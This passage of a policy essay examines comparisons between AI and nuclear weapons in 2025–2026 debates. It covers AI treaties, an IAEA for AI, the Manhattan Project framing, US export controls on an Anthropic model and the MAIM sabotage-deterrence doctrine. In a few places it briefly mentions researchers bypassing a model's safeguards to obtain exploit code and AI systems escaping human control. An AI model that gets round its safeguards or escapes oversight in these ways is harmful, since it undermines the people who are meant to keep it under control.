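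Sunak announced the summit eight days after the extinction statement, so the comparison may have had some influence. But he had already met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May and, according to the official account, discussed existential threats with them. His government had set aside £100 million for an AI taskforce in April. ChatGPT's sudden success and a wish to give Britain a leading role after Brexit could also explain the summit.

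Sunak used the comparison to explain what he was doing, but the record does not show that he would have acted differently without it. The Bletchley Declaration does not compare AI with nuclear weapons or pandemics. Its signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, where AI could add directly to an existing danger.

### How Cooper's sentence travelled

On 6 July 2026 Chatham House published *Britain's place in the new world order*, an essay by Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary. The essay is mostly about war, trade, climate change and Britain's alliances, and it compares AI with nuclear technology in only a few sentences, which The National quoted before publication. Cooper (2026) argued that the world had been able to rely on nuclear power and contain nuclear weapons only because the major powers had agreed on principles and safety commitments,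 and that they had no such agreement on AI. She said the nuclear agreement had come only after Hiroshima showed the technology's "terrifying power", and concluded: "We cannot afford to wait for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima before we act."

Cooper thought governments had waited for a disaster before agreeing on nuclear rules, and she wanted them to agree on AI rules before one happened. She assumed that AI could cause something terrible but did not estimate how many people it might kill. An "equivalent of Hiroshima" could mean an event with a similar death toll, or one that shocked governments as much.

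The Guardian, which had interviewed her, turned this into a statement about the danger itself. A repost preserves its headline: thenote.app's *AI poses ‘Hiroshima’-style threat to humanity without global rules, says Cooper*. Other outlets went on in the same direction:

- Bicer (2026), writing for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, began with a catastrophic "Hiroshima"-style risk.
- GMX's *Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper warns AI poses 'Hiroshima' threat without global rules* dropped the word "style" from its headline.
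- MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK Foreign Secretary Warns World Cannot Wait for 'AI Hiroshima'* kept her point about waiting in the headline, but its first sentence made AI a possible "Hiroshima-level threat to humanity".
- A blogger, the a.i.commons, in *The Real Hiroshima Risk*, wrote that she had warned of a danger "on the scale of Hiroshima".

Each change was small. "Hiroshima-style" is vague enough to cover what Cooper wrote, but "on the scale of Hiroshima" compares scale, which she did not do. Bicer, GMX and the Russian agency RIA Novosti all quoted her sentence further down, so anyone who read on could see the difference. Stan (2026) also used an alarming headline, *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*, but explained underneath that Cooper wanted the rules to come before the catastrophe.

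Someone who thinks Cooper said AI was as deadly as Hiroshima can reply that AI has not killed people on that scale. That does not answer the argument about timing, which is useful only before a disaster happens. A better objection to that argument is that rules written early may address the wrong danger, as Britain's pandemic plans did before COVID-19. The blogger accepted the claim about scale but used it to argue that, because a state had dropped the bomb, people should fear governments and large companies controlling AI together.

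Cooper's history is right about the order of events but makes the aftermath look easier than it was, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not take effect until 25 years after Hiroshima. The physicist Niels Bohr tried what Cooper recommends in 1944, when he urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, so that the three powers could agree on controls. They refused. Governments discussing AI have one advantage over Bohr, since everybody knows that the technology exists.

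The Chernobyl accident fits her argument better. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days. Governments had already been discussing voluntary guidelines for reporting nuclear accidents, but the disaster led them to adopt a treaty by late September. It requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours, and it came into force a month later. An obligation to report AI accidents would impose little burden, and governments could prepare a text now even if they were not yet ready to sign it.

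### Sanders and the candidates for the UN

In September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development should slow down, and President Donald Trump called the fear of AI a hoax. On 15 September CBS News asked Senator Bernie Sanders whether he equated AI with nuclear weapons. Gulf News' *Calls grow in Washington to treat AI risks like nuclear weapons controls* reports that he said no, because AI's potential danger was "probably greater than nuclear weapons". He was comparing the scale of the dangers, though his comparison concerned future AI systems that might exceed human intelligence and escape control.

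Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, have announced a bill that would permanently ban the development of superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and direct the United States to seek international agreements that stop other countries from building superintelligence. Sanders proposed up to 20 years in prison for anyone who broke the ban, and told CBS that the nuclear analogy was appropriate when discussing penalties. The American penalty for illegally making an atomic weapon is harsher, with a minimum of 25 years in prison. The nuclear law is also easier to apply, because a court can establish whether a device is an atomic bomb, but there is no agreed test for superintelligence.

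The proposed ban on superintelligence is stricter than most of the nuclear rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their bombs for the time being and allowed every country to build reactors. A closer model is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, whose members gave up a whole class of weapons. But they created no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union, a signatory, secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. A ban on superintelligence would therefore need a way to check what other countries were doing. Without one, the Sanders–Casar bill would stop American companies but rely on diplomacy to stop development elsewhere.

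The next day Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga had nominated for UN Secretary-General, called for the world to regulate AI as it does nuclear weapons. Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian account of her interview with the news agency AFP, quotes her as saying that the world was close to a third world war, which would be more dangerous because it would involve AI as well as nuclear weapons. She thought humanity's most important tasks were giving up nuclear weapons and regulating AI. She wanted Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, to cooperate instead of competing. In the interview she did not say which nuclear rules she would copy, and the existing rules have not achieved the abolition she wants, since nine countries still have nuclear weapons.

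One of her rivals was Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA. Legit.ng's *UN Secretary-General Race* quotes him as saying, when a debate turned to AI, that "the diffuse way in which models are developed" made an IAEA for AI difficult. He preferred a platform on which countries could work out rules of behaviour together without stifling innovation. His doubts deserve some weight because he might have been expected to recommend his own agency's methods. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October that he thought such an agency unlikely for much the same reason, the difficulty of controlling the technology's spread.

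### The Stubb and Støre call

On 21 September Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched an appeal at the UN in New York, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The appeal urges companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It urges governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain levels of capability.

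Støre likened the proposed institution to the IAEA when he spoke to the Norwegian newspaper VG, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The text the leaders signed contains no nuclear comparison. Støre's comparison suggests inspectors with a right of entry, but the leaders agreed to much less. A government can explore an institution for years without creating it, and a body that "enables" verification might never inspect anything itself.

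The list published that day had 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries by the next day in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, and the call remained open to others. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list, and the call is not binding (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Russia was also missing, so none of the five recognised nuclear powers had signed.

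The missing signatures matter more for AI than for most appeals because the companies that build the most capable models are mainly in the United States and China. The countries that signed can still make testing a condition of selling AI to their citizens, and the European Union's market is large enough to give companies a reason to comply. But those countries cannot stop an American or Chinese company from training a dangerous model at home.

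### The Trump–Xi meetings

Three days after the call, Trump received Xi at the White House. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to the White House fact sheet cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The fact sheet uses Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence". In The Business Times' *‘Under human control’*, Xi says the two countries have a responsibility to keep AI under human control, while Trump wants to leave it "exactly where it is".

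The channel has a clear nuclear precedent. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up a direct line the following year. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion.

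The AI channel does not yet have such a definition. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who will answer at each end. In the same article, Christopher LaRoche, a critic of the nuclear analogy, describes a case where a hotline could help. If AI agents from one country got into the other's infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could convince the other that nobody had ordered an attack. A hotline would let officials say so quickly, though not prove it, and perhaps shut the agents down together.

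After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. It covers more decisions than the public statement Joe Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which said humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is harder to hold either side to it.

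None of this amounts to international control. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Britain hopes to make progress when it chairs the G20 in 2027, but Krasodomski thinks it will need the support of both the United States and China (*How the UK should push for safer AI*, 2026).

### What the IAEA can and cannot do

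The IAEA grew out of President Dwight Eisenhower's proposal in December 1953 for an agency that would help other countries use nuclear energy peacefully. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later made that help part of what countries received in return for accepting inspection.

A country under full IAEA safeguards declares all its nuclear material and where it is held. Inspectors check the accounts, look for traces of nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to notice within about a month if enough separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium for one bomb has gone missing. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA drew up a voluntary additional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places, including undeclared ones, at short notice.

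The IAEA cannot force its way into a building or punish anyone. If it finds a violation, its board can report the country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. In 1992, for example, the IAEA's samples indicated that North Korea had extracted plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea refused, and the board reported it to the Security Council. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had noticed the problem fourteen years earlier, but other governments could not agree on a response that stopped North Korea.

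An AI body copied from the IAEA would need a counterpart to each thing the agency relies on.

| What the IAEA relies on | The counterpart for AI | The main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of nuclear material and plants | Declarations of large data centres and training runs | Companies hold much of the information and treat it as secret |
| A fixed quantity that triggers concern | A level of computing power or of dangerous ability | Someone would have to revise it every few months |
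| Help with peaceful uses in return for inspection | Access to the best models or chips | The countries that control them would have to share |
| Reports to the Security Council | Reports to a body that could impose penalties | The United States and China can both use the veto there |

A larger problem is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries that have given up the bomb. The five recognised nuclear powers voluntarily let the IAEA into some civilian plants, but it does not monitor their weapons. Under an exact copy for AI, inspectors would therefore visit countries without frontier AI and skip most of the companies that develop it. Some supporters of an IAEA for AI want oversight of those companies instead. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, argues for placing UN technical staff where companies produce and evaluate frontier models.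 He points out that Britain and the United States already test models through voluntary agreements, and asks why the other 191 UN members should not have the same assurance.

International inspection of AI models does not depend on AI resembling uranium. Companies already give testers from two governments access to their models, so they could technically give it to a third party too. The difficulty is political, because the American government would have to let foreigners examine what it regards as a strategic advantage.

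Access to the best models might persuade other countries to join. According to Accascina, the American government suspended Anthropic's most capable model for everyone in 2026, then released it to about a hundred American institutions two weeks later. European officials complained publicly about depending on such decisions. A country that wanted reliable access might accept inspections of its data centres in exchange, much as countries accepted nuclear inspections to get reactors.

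The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies when they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but neither wanted more countries to get nuclear weapons. The United States and China may share a similar interest in keeping models that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons away from criminals and terrorists. Such an agreement could work without either country slowing its AI development. Other countries might resent it, as India has long resented the nuclear treaty for letting only some countries have nuclear weapons. Stubb, Støre and their co-signatories seem to have anticipated this, since they ask for oversight that does not widen the gap between countries in access to AI.

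### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The Baruch Plan of 1946 was much more ambitious than the IAEA. It began with a report by a group under Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. The group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspection alone would fail, because if every country could run its own enrichment plants, inspectors would have to work out which ones were secretly serving a weapons programme. It proposed instead that an international authority own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Anyone else found operating such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever they said it was for.

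President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan at the UN in June 1946. Baruch added that violators should always be punished and that no country should be able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, once the controls were working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that countries first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls later. He also wanted to keep the veto. While the talks continued, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

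Each side had reasons to distrust the order of steps the other proposed. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and stop its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its only nuclear advantage in return for a promise that nobody could check. Historians still disagree about whether better terms would have led to an agreement. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he may have been unwilling to accept any agreement that stopped it.

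An AI agreement would face the same argument over who goes first. A permanent limit set at the level of today's best models would leave American companies ahead, and China could see it as Stalin saw Baruch's offer. A pause that applied only to the leading companies would let China catch up, which is one of Trump's reasons for rejecting it. The two countries could avoid part of this problem by accepting the same limit on the same day, with each able to check the other from the start. That was not possible in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb.

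The Acheson–Lilienthal group's reasoning about inspection is also useful for AI, because it is hard to tell from outside what a data centre is doing. If governments agreed that only licensed sites could run more than a certain number of advanced chips together, inspectors who found an unlicensed site above that limit would not have to work out what it was computing to establish a violation. The agreement would not affect models that are already public.

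In 1946 the United States, which led in nuclear technology, proposed international control, and the Soviet Union refused. In 2026 the American president opposes international regulation of AI, while Chinese president Xi Jinping calls for coordination on its risks. Xi risks little by saying this while American companies are ahead, and he has not publicly offered to open Chinese laboratories to foreign inspectors. If the United States offered mutual inspection, his response would show whether he is serious about coordination.

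## The comparison as an argument for racing and state control

The United States built the atomic bomb in a secret national programme meant to beat Germany, before offering in 1946 to put it under international control. Politicians who want their own country to reach advanced AI first usually have the secret programme in mind. They can agree with supporters of international control about how powerful AI will be, but conclude from this that their own country should control it.

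### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top annual recommendation "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), as quoted in War on the Rocks. AGI here means AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. The Commission suggested long-term government contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which puts an order ahead of other buyers' orders.

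These measures are milder than the name suggests. In the 1940s the government owned the bomb factories and the army ran the programme, whereas the Commission wanted the government to be a very large customer of private firms. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had gone further that June. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no startup could handle superintelligence.

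His forecast is most plausible if AI arrives as a single decisive machine that its owner can use for any task. If AI is instead an input to thousands of products, as electricity is, the state can control the military uses and leave the rest in private hands, as it does with jet engines.

Espionage is another argument for state control of AI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) considers it almost certain that the Chinese Communist Party has penetrated every leading American AI company. But the Manhattan Project is an awkward model for better security, since Soviet spies got into it despite the army's guards. A government programme could still protect AI better than companies do now, but it would need better security than the Manhattan Project had.

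Some proposals use the Manhattan Project label without calling for a race. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes a research programme on how powerful AI systems could go wrong, in which companies with security clearance would do the riskiest work. The essay argues that the IAEA grew out of ideas developed by people from the Manhattan Project, so the United States should build a national framework first, as a step towards international control.

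### What the government funded

In February 2025 Chris Wright, the American energy secretary, visited Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Oak Ridge had enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Wright's department runs the laboratories that came out of the original project, so the comparison also gave it a claim to lead the new one. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a post by the department on X: "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN".

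The main programme described in these terms is the Genesis Mission, which Donald Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order describes an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. It directed the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, where researchers could train AI models for science and automate experiments. The order provided no new money, because only Congress can do that. In December the department announced about $320 million for the work, along with agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. That first round of funding was roughly 1 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost in today's money.

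The department also chose four of its sites for private companies to build AI data centres and power plants. Three of them, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River, once produced material for the nuclear weapons programme.

An opinion article in the South China Morning Post calls the Manhattan comparison misleading. Firms such as DuPont worked on the bomb, but the government was in charge, whereas, according to the article, Genesis has reduced the American state from an owner to "a mere tenant". The companies are the tenants on the Department of Energy's land, but the article is right that they own the AI. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, had already pointed out that the main developers, the intellectual property and the investment were private, and that it was too late for governments to monopolise the technology.

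Genesis is a scientific computing programme that may well speed up research on materials or fusion. A government could have set one up without mentioning the atomic bomb. The race to AGI that the Commission wanted is happening mostly inside companies, with their investors' money.

### Whether winning the first race mattered

Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, but an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that the fear was mistaken. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme, because his advisers thought a bomb would take three to four years and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The Americans did not know this, but by the end of 1944 one of their intelligence teams had captured papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project because its purpose had gone, but almost everybody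 else carried on.

It is hard to blame the Americans for racing in 1942, when a wrong guess about Germany's progress could have been fatal. Their decision to continue in late 1944, after they had found evidence that Germany was not close to a bomb, is a better warning. A government that starts an AI race because of what it believes about China needs to keep checking that belief. If the belief turns out to be wrong, a programme with thousands of staff and a famous name will be difficult to stop.

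Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists the American nuclear monopoly after 1945 among the episodes that officials and experts compare with superintelligence. The monopoly lasted four years, during which the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. Being first therefore gave the United States less power over its rival than we might expect.

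Supporters of a race can reply that superintelligence would be more useful than a few dozen early bombs. It might, for example, find a way to disable a rival's weapons and laboratories before the rival caught up. That is possible, but the history of the bomb provides no evidence for it.

### Chips and North Korea

Selling a rival the means to catch up looks foolish if the aim is to stay ahead. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia supply AI chips to China "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". According to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026), he also said that the United States was many years ahead of China in making chips. UNN's *Humanity must wake up* reports that he used the comparison again in an essay a few days later.

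Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the comparison "lunacy" and "a lousy analogy" on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April, according to NDTV. He said he wanted the United States to win, but that turning China into an enemy was probably not the best way, and that a dialogue between researchers would be safer. He rejected the comparison again as a guest speaker on a Stanford course, saying it made no sense, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid*. Huang also opposes export controls on chips, which he considers a failure.

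Huang has a point about the analogy. Selling chips is closer to selling centrifuges than warheads, because a chip is only an ingredient. Most AI chips in China will also run ordinary services such as search and translation, while North Korea has no everyday use for a warhead. But Amodei's worry doesn't depend on the warhead comparison. Once a chip is in China, Nvidia cannot decide who uses it or for what, and the same chips that run a shopping site could help train a model for cyberattacks.

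The underlying dispute is about how short of good chips Chinese AI companies are, and how soon Chinese manufacturers could replace Nvidia's. If Amodei is right that those manufacturers are many years behind, export controls gain a lot of time. If they are close, the controls mostly take customers away from Nvidia and give its Chinese competitors a protected market. The comparison with North Korea doesn't help settle either question. Both men also have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese models. Their interests also overlap, because Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic.

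Nuclear policy also offers precedents for a middle course between selling chips freely and banning their sale. O'Keefe (2024), whose work Hatz reviews, modelled a plan called "Chips for Peace" on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and together restrict chips to countries that stayed out. Chinese companies could get chips if China accepted the rules, which would give China a reason to cooperate that a permanent ban does not. Hatz notes, however, that such clubs risk leaving the world more divided, as the nuclear one did.

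### The export controls of June 2026

Five months after Davos, the American government put export controls on a product of Amodei's company, Anthropic. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for defending their systems.

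On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government letter that barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. A note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, calls this the first known US use of export control powers of this kind.

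The letter gave little detail about the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, and the government did not publish a rebuttal. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions anonymous claims that officials feared a group linked to China would get access, but treats them as unconfirmed.

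The controls ended in stages:

- On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The same day OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a few customers and let the government vet each one.
- On 30 June, with Fable 5 still offline, CIA director John Ratcliffe spoke at an Amazon conference in Washington. He said it would be "not misplaced" to call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons".
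- Late the same day Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls, as Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported. Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*, an AFP report, describes Ratcliffe's remark as a tacit defence of the administration's hard line. He made the remark 18 days after the order, so it cannot have prepared the public to accept the order. The comparison may have influenced the officials who wrote the order, because Ratcliffe introduced it while describing conversations with Trump's other security and economic advisers. He did not say when those conversations took place, and the government has not published its reasoning.

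The government allowed Fable 5 back on general sale on terms that no government would accept for a nuclear weapon. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity. Before the model returned to sale, Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but refused more harmless requests.

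The episode looks much more like a product recall. On 6 May, five weeks before the order, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested that new models should be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). His comparison describes what happened in June better than Ratcliffe's does. A drug regulator also publishes its standards and lets companies appeal. Anthropic, which complained that both were missing, said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law that set out a fair and transparent process.

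The government kept some of its new influence after the controls ended. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help test them and computing power for government research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls this an uneasy truce and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would be harder if the government might switch off its products at any time. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that such government moves often get "half-reverted", but something usually stays in place, and the state ends up with a little more control each time.

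### A new nuclear club

The order of 12 June excluded the citizens of every other country, including allies, and this has a close nuclear precedent. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, but in August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain. This helped persuade the British government, within months, to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958.

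Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior executive at Sberbank, wants Russia to draw a similar conclusion about AI. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, is just over half state-owned and develops its own AI models. Vedyakhin told Reuters that countries with their own large language models were forming a new "nuclear club" that included Russia. He compares the two technologies by the influence they give a country and does not discuss how many people AI might kill.

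The club is an odd description of AI. AI models range from very good to useless, and a government that trains a mediocre one gains nothing that would deter an invader. Any country can also download and adapt a strong published model. Prestige probably accounts for some of the club's appeal. Barnhart (2022), another scholar Hatz reviews, treats the space race as a reminder of how much prestige drives technological competition.

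Vedyakhin's case is much stronger as an argument about dependence. A hospital or tax office that runs on a foreign model can lose access overnight, as Anthropic's customers abroad did on 12 June. But a country could guard against this by keeping a copy of a published model on its own computers or signing contracts with several suppliers. Either would cost far less than training a national model, although the country would have somewhat weaker AI and would not join the group of countries with their own models.

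### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

During the cold war neither superpower could win the nuclear race outright, because each could destroy the other even after being attacked. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, adapted the idea to AI as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

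It works as follows:

1. One country starts a project that might produce superintelligence and, with it, lasting dominance over everyone else.
2. Its rivals fear either that the project will succeed or that its makers will lose control of what they build. Both outcomes would be disastrous for them.
3. The rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project early. They could begin by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then openly attack its data centres or power supply with hackers and finally with missiles.
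4. The first country knows this, expects its project to fail, and does not make the attempt.

Mutual assured destruction relies on the threat of retaliation to deter a country from using a weapon it already has, whereas MAIM is meant to deter a country from building something by making sure the attempt fails.

Restraint depends on two calculations. Suppose a rival thinks there is a chance *q* that the project will give its owner lasting dominance, that it would lose *L* if this happened, and that an attack would cost it *R*, including any retaliation. It has reason to attack when

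*q × L > R*

The country running the project has a chance *p* of being stopped. It would gain *G* from success and lose *C* from a failed attempt, so it has reason to hold back when

*p × C > (1 − p) × G*

The first calculation shows why unclear thresholds are dangerous. If *L* is 100 and *R* is 20, the rival attacks once it puts *q* above 0.2. Suppose the rival thinks *q* is 0.3, while the country running the project thinks it is 0.1 and assumes its rival agrees. That country will continue the project because it believes it is safe, and its rival will attack.

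*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests placing the threshold at the point where AI systems carry out AI research by themselves, with each generation building a better one. This threshold is sensible in principle but has no clear date, because AI companies already use AI for a growing share of their research and the shift from assisting researchers to replacing them is gradual.

Progress is also hard to observe, because outsiders can learn little by looking at a data centre and a better algorithm may leave no trace. The rival would need spies inside the company. With good spies, *p* would be high and the threat might work. But if the company improved its security, as nearly everyone concerned about AI wants, the rival would know less and might attack because of a rumour. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so a company might mistake its own bug for sabotage by a foreign government.

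MAIM's supporters can cite precedents such as Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 without starting a war. But Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. An AI company could recover faster, because it can keep copies of its model's weights in several places. An attack on one data centre would delay the project without destroying the trained model, so the attacker would have to strike repeatedly.

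The risk of escalation is higher between the United States and China than it was with Iran, which could not hit back at American cities with nuclear weapons. Both countries have nuclear weapons that can reach the other's cities, and a missile fired at a data centre in either one would be an act of war. AI data centres also serve hospitals, banks and offices, so an attack meant only to stop a training run would hurt many people who had nothing to do with it. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building data centres far from cities and agreeing in advance which kinds of sabotage each side should expect. Both measures would help, but a government that believed it was about to lose everything might not keep to the agreement.

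Baum and colleagues (2022), whom Hatz also reviews, took nearly the opposite lesson from nuclear deterrence. They suggested that rivals could coexist if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. If those threats worked, MAIM would fail, because it needs data centres to be vulnerable and nobody would dare to sabotage them.

MAIM also conflicts with the proposed Manhattan Project for AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a huge government programme to reach superintelligence would be easy to see and would provoke the sabotage they describe. The original Manhattan Project was safe from sabotage because it was secret and its enemies could not reach New Mexico, but a programme that an American commission recommends in a public report lacks that protection.

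### Gibbons and the Manhattan Project mindset

In September 2026, Rebecca Gibbons argued in War on the Rocks that the "Manhattan Project mindset" was misdirecting AI policy. She thinks earlier writers on the nuclear comparison neglected the Manhattan Project framing, safety, and who has authority to act. She wants to give the American government more time and space to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, a goal that is hard to combine with a race.

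The bomb programme's safety record supports her concern. At Hanford in Washington State, the government produced plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb and then for the cold war arsenal, and stored the radioactive waste in underground tanks, many of which later leaked. Hanford's managers knew the waste was dangerous, but they needed the plutonium quickly and put off dealing with it. The Energy Department is still cleaning up the site and expects the remaining work to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, several times the cost of the whole Manhattan Project. If an AI programme built a model it could not control and put off dealing with the problem, it might not get a chance to fix it.

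Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison useful for thinking about authority. She likens a chief executive's power to release a model to the president's sole power to order a nuclear launch. Members of Congress have already proposed limits on the president's power to launch first, and polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with it. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch.

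This problem would remain if AI were put under national security control, because the decision would move from a chief executive to a president or minister, who might be better placed to weigh the public interest but would also have the power of the state behind them. In June the government withdrew a widely used product with a letter that took effect at once and gave no detailed reasons. Leicht, who thinks more state control is inevitable, wants security measures that share out some of the power instead of only concentrating it. Congress could start by requiring a second official to approve any order to withdraw a product, and requiring the government to explain the order in writing to the company.

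## Politicians and critics who reject the comparison

Advocates of an AI treaty and those who want to win an AI race mostly agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. But President Donald Trump has called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. Some scholars also reject the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, for largely unrelated reasons.

### Trump's posts and the "AI Force"

On 14 September 2026, Trump answered the AI executives' calls for a slowdown with six posts on Truth Social, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026). He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and wrote that the idea of AI destroying the world was "even wilder" than the "Global Warming Scam" or the investigations into his links with Russia. The longest post, which RedState's *Trump* (2026) reprints, added Ukraine and his two impeachments to the list.

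Trump also wrote that the people warning about AI and complaining about data centres were the same ones who had warned about climate change. The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social* (2026) quotes another post in which he argued that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

Polling contradicts the claim about "the same people". In a Fox News poll that July, reported by the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI, 70 per cent of voters opposed data centres in their own towns, so the opponents must include many of Trump's supporters.

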